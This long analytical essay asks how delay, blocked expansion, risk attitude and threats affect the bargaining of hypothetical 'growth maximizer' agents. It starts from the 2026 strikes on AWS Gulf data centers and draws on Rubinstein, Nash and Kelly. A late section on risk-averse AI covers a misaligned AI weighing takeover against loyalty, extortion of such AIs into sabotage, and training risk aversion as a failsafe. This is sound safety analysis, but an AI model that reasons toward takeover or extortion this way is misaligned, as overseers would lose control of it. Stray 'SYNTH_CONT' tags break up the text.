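In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, some of the most valuable fixed capital in the technology industry. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power and storage from data centers around the world. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cloud runs in buildings with addresses that drones can hit. A growth-maximizing AI wouldn't care about Amazon's customers and obligations, but it would need similar buildings to grow.

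The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At the start of March, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it, according to a company statement reported in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the structures and cut their power, and in some places water used to put out fires did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

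AWS divides each of its regions into physically separate availability zones with their own power, cooling and networks, so that a region can survive an accident that disables one of them. Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* explains that this design doesn't protect against a coordinated attack on several zones. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one. In April, after another attack, Bahrain lost a second zone and went completely offline.

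Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. It first expected to restore connections to the burning UAE site within "several hours", then said recovery would take "at least a day", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reports that Amazon later suspended billing in its Bahrain and UAE regions and expected repairs to take several months.

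On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes both of the company's updates. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. It said that it had "exhausted every option" for restoring whatever customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

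Whether a loss was temporary or permanent depended mostly on whether the data had been copied. Most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Those whose only copy was in Bahrain lost it. A growth maximizer would presumably keep several copies of anything useful in places far apart, since copies within the same region were not enough here.

The loss was small for Amazon as a whole. Haranas reports that the company plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about $600 million a day, and that a new data center campus in Louisiana costs $6 billion. If replacing everything in the Gulf cost as much as that campus, the bill would equal about ten days of Amazon's capital spending. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while the Bahrain region was offline.

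But recovering from a loss equal to ten days' spending can take much longer than ten days. Bahrain will have been offline for most of a year by the time of the next update, and a company can't quickly buy replacement capacity when everyone is short of it. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that computing capacity was scarce and that Amazon was building now for returns in two to four years. The setback formula leaves out such delays because it assumes that an agent can immediately use its remaining capital to build replacements. How much an agent loses from such a delay depends on the value of time.

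The strikes did not drive investors out of the region. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in April that the conflict had dampened the company's outlook for the very short term but not the long term (*AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that a forum in June heard that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Both statements come from people with business there to protect. Leaving a region is also harder after building in it, as Vernon would have expected.

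Plans for new buildings did change. The UAE had intended to put a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, as a potential target and showed its previously undisclosed location on a map. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on six people familiar with the matter, reports that the first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection and the rest will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground or inside mountains, and the new design includes drone and missile interceptors. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

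Dispersal reduces how much one strike can destroy. If an attack that would have destroyed half of a single campus destroys only a tenth of a network, the setback time at g = 0.30 falls from 2.3 years to about four months. A growth maximizer could disperse its data centers too, and it would have reason to, because Hall (2026) reports in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* that data centers in Russia and Ukraine have also come under attack. But interceptors and tunnels cost money that could have bought more computers. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would add to the cost of the Emirati project or how long they would delay it, but the UAE will pay for them even if Iran never attacks the site.

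## What delay and blocked expansion cost a growth maximizer

Iran's drones destroyed some of Amazon's equipment and set the company back most of a year in Bahrain. An enemy can also cause a delay without destroying anything, for example by closing a port, refusing to sell lithium or, as in Thompson's model, withholding future production. How much a delay hurts a growth maximizer depends on what it is maximizing and who else is growing in the meantime.

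### Stock at a fixed date

Suppose a stock maximizer's holdings grow at a continuous rate g and something stops all growth for d years. At its deadline T, the maximizer will have e^(−gd) times the stock it would otherwise have had. At g = 0.30, a one-year stoppage reduces the final stock by 26%, whether T is five or fifty years away and whether the agent owns one mine or a thousand. Losing 26% of its capital on the first day would reduce the final stock by the same amount.

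A permanent block on expansion is worse than a delay. The company that starts with 100 would own 40,300 after 20 years if it kept expanding. If its opponents stop it from expanding after year ten, it ends with about 2,000, which is 95% less.

These figures assume that growth stays exponential until T, which isn't possible for long. Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power. An economy that grew from there at a rate of 0.30 per year would need the whole output of the Sun after 104 years and that of the Milky Way after 188, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. From then on, growth depends on travel. A civilization that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it started, so a one-year delay reduces its volume after 1,000 years by only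 about 0.3%.

### Stock in the very long run

An agent that has no deadline and wants the largest stock it can ever have faces a different limit. The universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies away from us until even light sent from here could never reach them. Ord calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and shrinks in volume by about one part in 5 billion a year.

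| What the agent counts | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Stock at T, growing at 0.30 | 26% |
| Stock at T, growing at 0.03 | 3% |
| Volume settled after 1,000 years at constant speed | 0.3% |
| Galaxies it can ever reach | 0.00000002% |

By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. The proportions are much the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion.

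The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* by counting lives. He estimated that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if only biological humans could live around other stars. But galaxies last for billions of years, so for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The arithmetic is the same for an agent that wants matter rather than lives.

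Christiano used this reasoning too when he defended the strategy-stealing assumption. He wrote that colonizing space sooner would bring in more resources, but he didn't think the effect was large, because our decisions shift the timetable by decades while astronomical events take millions of millennia.

A threat of delay can still influence an agent that counts its stock in the very long run, even though waiting loses it only a tiny share of that stock, because a bargain depends on how the delay compares with the thing in dispute. The share lost to a year's delay, one part in 5 billion, is three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second. If fighting over the Solar System would put back the agent's whole expansion by a year, it would do better to give up the Solar System and leave. It will want something on Earth only if that thing helps it to leave sooner, so it will compare the time gained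 by having it with the time lost in getting it. Suppose that the mining company has such aims, owns 1,000 and grows at 0.30. The lithium deposit, worth 10, would bring its expansion forward by 12 days, and losing turbines worth 5 would put it back by 6. Losing the turbines would still cancel half of the gain from the deposit, just as it did for a company with a deadline.

A permanent block would also be serious for this agent. If its opponents could confine it to our Local Group of galaxies forever, it would have 55 galaxies out of 20 billion. It would lose less by waiting 10 billion years, about 80% of the galaxies by Ord's estimate.

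These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. If it grew denser, Ord notes, the universe could tear itself apart within a finite time, and ambitious civilizations would have to be much less patient. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) instead finds compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, based on data from an instrument that maps galaxies and on other observations. One of its models gives a 93.8% preference to a future that may end in the collapse of the universe. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (Bamonti, 2026) argues that the data count against the standard history of cosmic expansion but do not establish that dark energy changes, since a modified theory of gravity could produce the same expansion history. Either way, a one-year delay would be a serious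 loss only if the end were very close by cosmic standards.

### Falling behind a rival

A share maximizer loses nothing if everyone has to wait. But if two equal rivals grow at a rate of 0.30 per year and only one of them stops for a year, its share falls from 50% to 43% and stays there after it resumes growing.

The people of the valley can hurt a share maximizer more by selling the deposit to its competitor than by leaving the lithium in the ground. A stock maximizer would not care which they did. Suppose that the company and its one competitor each own 100. If the company gets the deposit, its share rises from 50% to 52.4%. If nobody gets it, the share stays at 50%, and if the competitor buys it, the share falls to 47.6%. The sale also brings the inhabitants money.

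The faster everyone is growing, the more an actor loses from a short delay. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the governance of space, considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In its model, the builders use the power from their collectors to make more collectors, and after four years they have about 80 times the area they started with. An actor that starts four years late would have to invest $40 billion to match a first mover's $500 million. This implies a continuous growth rate of about 1.1 per year, so a one-year delay leaves an actor with a third of the stock it would otherwise have had. The essay's estimates of construction time are the author's own and quite speculative. One commenter replied that a one-year gap would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would choose to wait. An agent with such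 a strong reason not to wait has a lot to lose if someone else can delay it.

In these examples the straggler still keeps a share, but it can lose everything if territory goes to whoever arrives first. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines two groups that set out from the same place to claim as much of the universe as they can. The richer group uses its extra energy to send faster probes to the same destinations, so it arrives first everywhere. Delay has the same effect. If two rivals in the same solar system can travel equally fast, the one that leaves a year later finds every destination taken.

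A delay does much less damage if the rivals start far apart. If both spread at close to the speed of light from homes D light-years apart, and one sets out d years late, where d is less than D, the late rival's eventual share is (1 − d/D)/2, ignoring the expansion of space. A one-year delay cuts its share from 50% to 37.5% if the homes are four light-years apart, but only to 49.5% if they are a hundred light-years apart.

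Leaving late also doesn't have to mean arriving late. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. In another of his examples, one group controls 80% of the Solar System's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light-years away, which it reaches in 240 years. Its slower rival would need 361 years to make the same direct trip. But if the rival first gathers material from nearby stars, spending at least 7 years and no more than 40 on this, it can arrive after 214 years. An agent that had to postpone its long voyages could therefore use the time to prepare, unless its opponents stopped it from gathering anything. Sandberg regards the first group's neglect of nearby resources as a major strategic mistake, so this strategy wouldn't work against a careful rival.

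Arriving first also matters to the patient stock maximizer. Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion is the loss from a year's delay for an agent with no rivals. If a rival is nearby and settled territory is safe from attack, the same delay could deprive the maximizer of nearly all the galaxies it would otherwise have had.

### Whether latecomers can take settled territory

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed resource, because the owner can use scorched-earth tactics. An owner able to turn matter into energy can waste everything before the invader gets hold of it, so the invader gains nothing for the resources it spent. Sandberg notes an exception for invaders that want something other than resources. A share maximizer is one such invader. If it and the owner each have 100 units, and it spends 5 on an attack that leads the owner to burn 20, its share rises from 50% to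 54% (95 of 175). The tactic also suits some owners better than others, since a human-centered party might burn an asteroid but would hardly burn the valley.

Physics may protect owners even if they are unwilling to burn anything. Beren Millidge, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), points out that invasion ships must carry the fuel to slow down on arrival all the way there. By Sandberg's formula, a probe traveling at 87% of the speed of light needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload if it brakes with a perfect rocket, and more than 60,000 times if it uses nuclear fusion. The first settlers need the same fuel, but they face no defenders when they land. Robert Wiblin draws on Millidge's analysis to argue that mature civilizations will probably keep whatever galaxies they are the first to colonize.

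An attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't need to brake, so this argument protects an owner against conquest much better than against destruction. It also doesn't apply very well inside the Solar System. The essay on Dyson swarms points out that a latecomer can build its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the first mover's, so an agent there may be able to recover from being a year behind.

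If settled territory is easy to hold, an opponent's power to delay a growth maximizer gives the most leverage before expansion begins. A growth maximizer whose launch from Earth is stopped could lose billions of galaxies to a rival, but nobody can catch its probes once they have left. Anyone who hopes to restrain it by threatening delay would have to get concessions early and find some way to make them last.

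### Rubinstein's bargaining model

In the valley example, the two sides split the difference by assumption. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived the split from how much each side loses by waiting.

Suppose the company and the valley want to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they wait one round, and then the player who refused makes a proposal. This can go on forever, but each player would rather have its slice sooner. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a slice by c for the company and by v for the valley, where c and v are both less than 1.

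Let x be the share that the company gets when it is the one proposing, and y the share that the valley gets when the valley proposes. If the valley refuses the company's proposal, the best it can expect is y in the next round, which is worth vy to it now. The company therefore offers exactly vy and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − vy

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − cx. Putting the second equation into the first gives

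x = (1 − v)/(1 − cv)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither player ever relies on a threat it would not carry out. The valley accepts the first offer, so nobody waits, but what each player would have lost by waiting determines the terms.

Now let the rounds become very short. Write r for the company's discount rate, meaning the rate at which a slice loses value for it with waiting, and s for the valley's. If a round lasts h years, then c = e^(−rh) and v = e^(−sh). For small h, 1 − v is close to sh and 1 − cv is close to (r + s)h, so the h cancels and the company's share is

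s/(r + s)

Each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. They split evenly if their rates are equal, and otherwise the more patient side gets more.

A growth maximizer has no human impatience, but if it judges outcomes by its stock at a fixed date T, it acts as if it were impatient. If its stock grows at rate g, a dollar received at time t becomes e^(g(T − t)) dollars by T, and a dollar received a year later becomes only e^(−g) times as much. This ratio doesn't depend on t or T, so a growth rate of g acts exactly like a discount rate of g.

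If the company grows at 0.30 and the inhabitants invest their money at 0.03, the company's share is 0.03/0.33, or about 9%. Without threats, the two sides are dividing the $4 million between $6 million and $10 million for the lithium. The company would keep about $360,000 of that and pay $9.64 million instead of $8 million. The split is similar even if the rounds aren't very short. With one offer a year, the company gets 10.5% if it makes the first offer and 7.8% if the valley does.

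Rapid growth therefore weakens the company's bargaining position in this model. Delay keeps the company from investing money that would grow quickly, while the inhabitants have few places to invest and so lose less by waiting.

### What the delay holds up

The 9% depends on what the dispute delays. In the valley, it delays only the company's gain from the deal. The rest of the company's business keeps growing, and so does the money it has set aside for the purchase. A year without agreement costs the company 26% of that gain, which is trivial for a large company. But the formula doesn't include the company's size, and a company that values money in proportion to its amount won't hold out from pride.

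The result depends on the gain being worth 30% a year to the company. If the company can borrow without limit at 3%, it can cover the delay with a loan, and a late dollar costs it only the interest. Both sides then have the same discount rate and get equal shares. The inhabitants' 3% is also an assumption. People who need the money for a hospital this winter may be more impatient than any investor, and people under siege almost certainly would be.

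A stock maximizer with no deadline would do no better in the dispute over the lithium, even though it loses only one part in 5 billion from a year's delay overall. Getting the deposit now would bring its expansion forward by 12 days, but in a year the company will be larger and the same deposit will save it only 9 days. That is again a loss of 26%, so its share is still 9%. Patience would help it in a dispute over something it can't use yet, such as a galaxy it won't reach for a million years. It would lose practically nothing by agreeing a century late about that galaxy, so if the other side had any reason to hurry, the maximizer would get nearly everything under the formula.

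The company has much more to lose if the dispute stops its whole business. For a company that owns $1 billion, a one-year blockade would cost as much as giving up $259 million today, even though the dispute is over only $4 million. Rubinstein also analyzed the case in which each player pays a fixed cost for every round, regardless of its share, and found that the player with the lower cost gets the entire amount. A valley that could impose such a blockade at little cost to itself would therefore get all of the $4 million. If the company could also blockade the valley, the outcome would depend on whose costs were lower.

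The company may also be able to buy lithium elsewhere. If it would gain $1 million by doing so, it will not accept a gain of $360,000 here, and the inhabitants can ask for at most $9 million. Delay has its full effect only if the growth maximizer has nowhere else to expand in the meantime.

Rubinstein's model assumes that the players do nothing to each other while they wait, which doesn't fit a dispute that involves dams and saboteurs. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the players' actions during each round of disagreement determine what they earn in that round. If both are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria, and in some of them rational, fully informed players delay agreement. The 9% would then be one of several possible outcomes. Discount rates alone would not determine the outcome or the length of the delay, which also depends on what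 the players can earn or inflict while they disagree.

People in laboratories don't follow the formula closely either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all had a significant effect on the outcome. Its model needed a bias toward refusing unequal offers to explain how far the players' opening proposals moved from one bargain to the next. An indifferent growth maximizer would presumably have no such bias, so it would take 9% if that was the best it could get, while a human in its place might reject the offer as an insult. The inhabitants might offer an even split because it seemed fair.

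### Whether locusts are the easiest to delay

A speed maximizer seems to have the most to lose from delay, because delay is what it wants to avoid. Carlsmith's locusts aren't the only agents that would burn a galaxy to save time. If each year of delay loses three galaxies, even a stock maximizer would burn one to bring its whole expansion forward by a year. But the locusts would go on to burn all the others as well.

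How much a year's delay matters to a locust depends on what it means by speed. If it wants to finish burning everything within its reach as early as possible, a year hardly matters. Ord calculates that, even at the speed of light, it takes 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and about 100 billion to reach 99% of them. A locust with this aim is nearly as patient as the stock maximizer with no deadline.

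A locust that cares about how fast it is consuming resources now is much more exposed to delay and blocked expansion. With a discount rate of 3 against the valley's 0.03, it would get 1% of whatever they were dividing. It also has few reserves like those that helped German industry withstand the raids on Schweinfurt, so a blockade would affect it almost at once. The blockade would have to avoid fighting, since a battle might count as consumption.

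Such an agent would also give up future expansion for a small immediate gain. The inhabitants could offer it fuel today in exchange for leaving some distant territory alone, and it would accept, because fuel that it can't burn for a thousand years is worth almost nothing to it. But they would need a way to enforce the agreement, because the agent would want to burn the territory's fuel once it got there.

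Even this locust is not always the easiest of the three to hurt. If someone stops it for a year, it loses a year of burning and then resumes. But a share maximizer that leaves the Solar System a year after an equally fast rival may never get anything outside it. If the share maximizer has no close rival, it loses very little by waiting, and the locust loses more from the same delay.

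## How attitude to risk changes what a growth maximizer will concede

Most threats are uncertain. The enemy may be bluffing, its missiles may miss, or guards may catch its saboteurs. What a growth maximizer will give up to remove such a risk depends on how it ranks gambles, and agents that want only more resources can rank them differently. One might want the highest expected stock of resources, averaged over all possible outcomes, while another might want the highest long-run rate of growth. The second agent is far more cautious.

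### The Kelly criterion

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even money. The wire sometimes garbles a result, so each result he receives is correct with probability p.

He maximizes his expected capital by betting everything each time. If p is 60%, each bet multiplies his expected capital by 1.2, so after ten bets it is about 6.2 times what he started with. But he has only a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times his original stake by then, and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If he never stops, he will go broke with probability one.

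Suppose that he instead bets a fixed fraction b of his capital. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + b and a loss multiplies it by 1 − b. Over many bets, his growth rate per bet almost certainly settles at

G = p ln(1 + b) + (1 − p) ln(1 − b)

The growth rate is highest when b = 2p − 1, which is 20% in the example, and the gambler's capital then grows by about 2% per bet. Kelly showed that a gambler who bets this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

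Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his capital at each bet. Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how the gambler valued money. Economists, by contrast, usually use a logarithmic scale to describe the preferences of someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest his winnings, he should maximize his expected gain. If the betting stopped after a set number of rounds, his best strategy would depend on how he compared being broke with having a fortune.

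A stock maximizer with a deadline therefore may not be a Kelly agent, which maximizes its long-run growth rate. If it values its final stock in proportion to the amount, it is risk-neutral and will bet everything every time, however distant the deadline. The earlier calculations about growth maximizers assumed a risk-neutral agent.

### Risky threats against 100 units of capital

Suppose that an agent owns 100 units. If it refuses a demand, there is a probability q that an enemy will destroy a fraction f of its capital, and if it gives in, the danger disappears. A risk-neutral agent will concede up to a fraction qf. A Kelly agent will concede up to a fraction c, where the logarithm of what it keeps equals the expected logarithm if it refuses:

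ln(1 − c) = q ln(1 − f), so c = 1 − (1 − f)^q

| Threat | Most a risk-neutral agent concedes | Most a Kelly agent concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10% chance of losing 5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10% chance of losing 90 | 9 | 20.6 |
| 10% chance of losing 99 | 9.9 | 36.9 |
| 10% chance of losing everything | 10 | Any amount short of 100 |

Attitude to risk makes no difference to the certain threat, because the agent has no gambles to compare. It makes almost no difference when the threat is to a small part of the agent's capital.

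The Kelly agent's figures are easier to understand as setback times. Setback time depends on the logarithm of what is left, so an agent that values resources logarithmically is in effect measuring losses in years of growth. At g = 0.30, a 10% chance of losing 90 units sets it back nine months on average, as does giving up 20.6 units for certain. It regards total loss as infinitely bad because it could never recover.

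A floor at zero therefore doesn't protect a Kelly agent. It would give up nearly all its capital to avoid even a 1% chance of total ruin, much like someone who dreads an atrocity. But total ruin is hard to inflict on an agent whose property is scattered. If an attack would leave even a millionth of the agent's capital intact, the agent would give up 75 units, rather than 100, to avoid a 10% chance of it.

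### Whether markets select for Kelly agents

*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, gives a reason to expect Kelly agents. In its model, investors repeatedly buy assets whose payoffs depend on chance. If all of them save the same proportion of their wealth, an investor who knows the true odds and maximizes expected logarithmic growth ends up with nearly everything. Other investors' shares can shrink to nothing even if they pursue their own preferences rationally.

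The condition about saving matters because a patient investor who saves more can make up for worse bets. In Blume and Easley's later models, investors choose how much to save, markets let them insure against every risk, and the economy's total output is bounded. Patience and accurate beliefs then determine who survives, and attitude to risk has no effect. The 1992 model fits growth maximizers better than it fits people, because growth maximizers have no reason to consume anything except to grow, and so would all save as much as they could.

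Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, also describe Dutta and Radner's result that firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving forever. This is weaker evidence about growth maximizers, because paying dividends uses up cash that could have covered later losses, and a growth maximizer would keep that cash.

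Selection can also be slow. Suppose that a thousand of Kelly's gamblers start with 1 unit each and bet everything they have on separate games, with a 60% chance of winning each bet. After ten bets, about six of them still have money, with 1,024 units each. Together they own about 6,200 units on average, while a thousand gamblers betting 20% of their money each time would own about 1,500. After twenty bets, there is a 96% chance that all the bold gamblers are broke. So a very rich growth maximizer early in a boom may be a bold one that has been lucky. And we may learn little from past selection about a gamble that comes only once, such as a bid for control of the Solar System.

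### Risk aversion and the terms of a deal

Nash's bargaining solution picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility over the disagreement point. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, when the possible agreements involve no risk, making one bargainer more risk-averse never hurts the other and generally helps. The usual explanation for why attitude to risk matters even when two people are dividing a fixed sum is that holding out for more risks a breakdown. Rasmusen (2020) models this in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, where each player chooses how tough to be, toughness can make the talks fail, and the more risk-averse player gets less.

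For a rich growth maximizer, the effect is tiny. Suppose the mining company is a Kelly agent with $1 billion, the valley is risk-neutral, and they are dividing the $4 million gain from the lithium without threats. Nash's solution gives the company about $1,000 less than half. If the gain were equal to the company's whole capital, the company would get 45% of it. If the gain were a hundred times the company's capital, it would get 23%.

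*Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977) uses a measure called "fear of ruin" that helps to explain these numbers. It is the extra gain an agent wants for accepting a small probability of ruin, divided by that probability. This equals u(x)/u′(x), where u is the agent's utility, set to zero at ruin, and u′ is its marginal utility. A risk-neutral agent with 100 units has a fear of ruin of 100, so it wants about 1 unit for accepting a 1% risk. No gain is enough to make a Kelly agent accept a risk of total loss. In a bargain, "ruin" means falling back to the disagreement point, and Nash's solution divides the gain so that both sides have the same fear of ruin. The more timid side gets less, because its fear only falls to the other side's level when its share is smaller.

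Kurz and Aumann applied the idea to a society where the majority can tax away anyone's income, but each citizen can destroy his income to keep the majority from taking it. A citizen's tax equals his fear of ruin minus a constant credit. If two people have the same income, the more fearful one pays more.

The 1981 theorem has an exception for risky agreements. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a bargainer when the agreement itself might leave him worse off than no agreement, since the other side must compensate him for the risk. Suppose the inhabitants invite a small company with 10 units to invest 8 of them in a shaft that has an even chance of yielding nothing. A risk-neutral company will agree if success returns at least 16, while a Kelly agent needs at least 48.

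A victim of extortion also faces a risky agreement, because the extortionist may take the money and attack anyway. Suppose that paying cuts the chance of losing 99% of one's capital from 10% to 5%, rather than to zero. The most a risk-neutral agent would pay then falls from 9.9% to 5.2% of its capital, and the most a Kelly agent would pay falls from 36.9% to 20.6%. The Kelly agent would still pay about four times as much, because refusing is risky too.

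The theorem also fails in some other models. Osborne found that when bargainers have incomplete information, a player's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent, and a player may even want to appear more risk-averse than he is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* shows that risk aversion can raise a player's payoff under alternating offers even with full information. So a Kelly agent doesn't always get worse terms than a risk-neutral one, though it will always give up more to remove a given chance of a large loss.

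### Whether boldness is an advantage

Risk-neutral growth maximizers, arguably the ones worth worrying about, are hard to intimidate with unlikely disasters, but they will still concede if an attack is likely enough. To get 36.9 units from a risk-neutral agent by threatening a loss of 99, an opponent has to raise the chance of attack from 10% to 37%. If the attack is certain to follow a refusal, risk neutrality doesn't reduce what the agent will concede.

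Boldness matters more when the growth maximizer is the one issuing threats. In Christiano's example, risk-neutral agents with 1% of the world would threaten to destroy it if they saw more than a 2% chance of winning half. Kelly agents would never make that threat if failure meant total ruin. Even if failure left them with a hundredth of their holdings, they would need a 54% chance of success. A human-centered party is therefore better off facing a Kelly agent, which is easier to deter and less willing to stake its existence on extortion. This doesn't help the valley much, because the company loses only 2 by opening the dam, and a rich Kelly agent would risk that about as readily as a risk-neutral one.

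### Risk-averse AI

Some researchers want to deliberately make AI systems risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with the wrong goals that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral AI would stay loyal only if offered more than half the universe. The paper proposes training AIs toward the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so the universe is worth little more to such an AI than a few hundred dollars. It would stay loyal for $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that its developers would pay.

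Forethought prefers this function to a logarithmic one partly because a logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough prize could always tempt the AI to rebel. An AI with the proposed function also doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer.

But this function would make a rich AI very easy to extort. Suppose it has $1 million and faces a 10% chance of losing everything. It would pay all but $230 to remove the risk, while a risk-neutral AI would pay at most $100,000. An enemy could demand sabotage instead of money.

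Forethought's discussion of rival bidders suggests a defense against extortion. An AI of this kind cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is, so outsiders can't outbid its developers if the AI trusts the outsiders less. Credibility should also matter more than size for threats. If refusing an extortionist carries a 10% chance of losing everything, and helping him carries a 60% chance that the developers will notice and take everything away, the AI will refuse. The defense fails if the extortionist is more credible than the developers.

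Whether training can produce this attitude is uncertain. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically high stakes. The original model chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. Two kinds of fine-tuning raised this to around 70%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues consider the effect substantial but too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

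Without such training, models that reason step by step may lean toward risk neutrality. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models' choices between gambles with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, while those of leading conversational models correlated at less than 0.5. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. The gambles came from only three basic pairs and involved hypothetical money, so the models had nothing at stake.

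An agent's attitude to risk may also change with its circumstances. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies agents that must survive to keep acting, and finds that they can become risk-averse or risk-seeking, depending on their state and how much time they have left. For example, an agent that has 5 units and needs 10 to survive the night will take almost any bet that might double what it has. A growth maximizer could therefore become harder to frighten after an opponent has destroyed most of its capital.

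## How a counter-threat changes the bargain

The mining company has threatened to drown the old town, and the inhabitants have thought about wrecking its turbines. The standard method for combining the two threats to find the price of the deposit comes from the mathematician John Nash.

### Nash's two stages

Nash's original bargaining solution took the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, as fixed. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the bargainers determine it. Each side first makes a binding announcement of what it will do if the talks fail, and the two announcements together determine the disagreement point. The sides then make a deal, and Nash's earlier rule divides what they gain by not carrying out their threats. If they can pay each other in money, and both value money in proportion to its amount, they gain equally.

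Let s be the largest total that the two sides can have between them if they cooperate, and let d₁ and d₂ be what they would have if the talks failed. Cooperation adds s − d₁ − d₂. Each side gets half of this on top of its disagreement payoff, so side 1 ends up with

d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂)

and side 2 with ½s − ½(d₁ − d₂).

The division depends only on the difference d₁ − d₂. Side 1 therefore wants a threat that makes this difference as large as possible, even if carrying it out would leave side 1 worse off, and side 2 wants to make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, so it has a value, which is the difference that side 1 can guarantee and that side 2 can hold it to. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) show that each side gets half of the largest joint payoff, plus half of the game's value for side 1 and minus half for side 2.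 Other theorists started from different ideas, such as Howard Raiffa's imagined arbitrator, but Kalai and Kalai point out that their solutions all coincide with Nash's when side payments are possible.

### Two fortunes of 100

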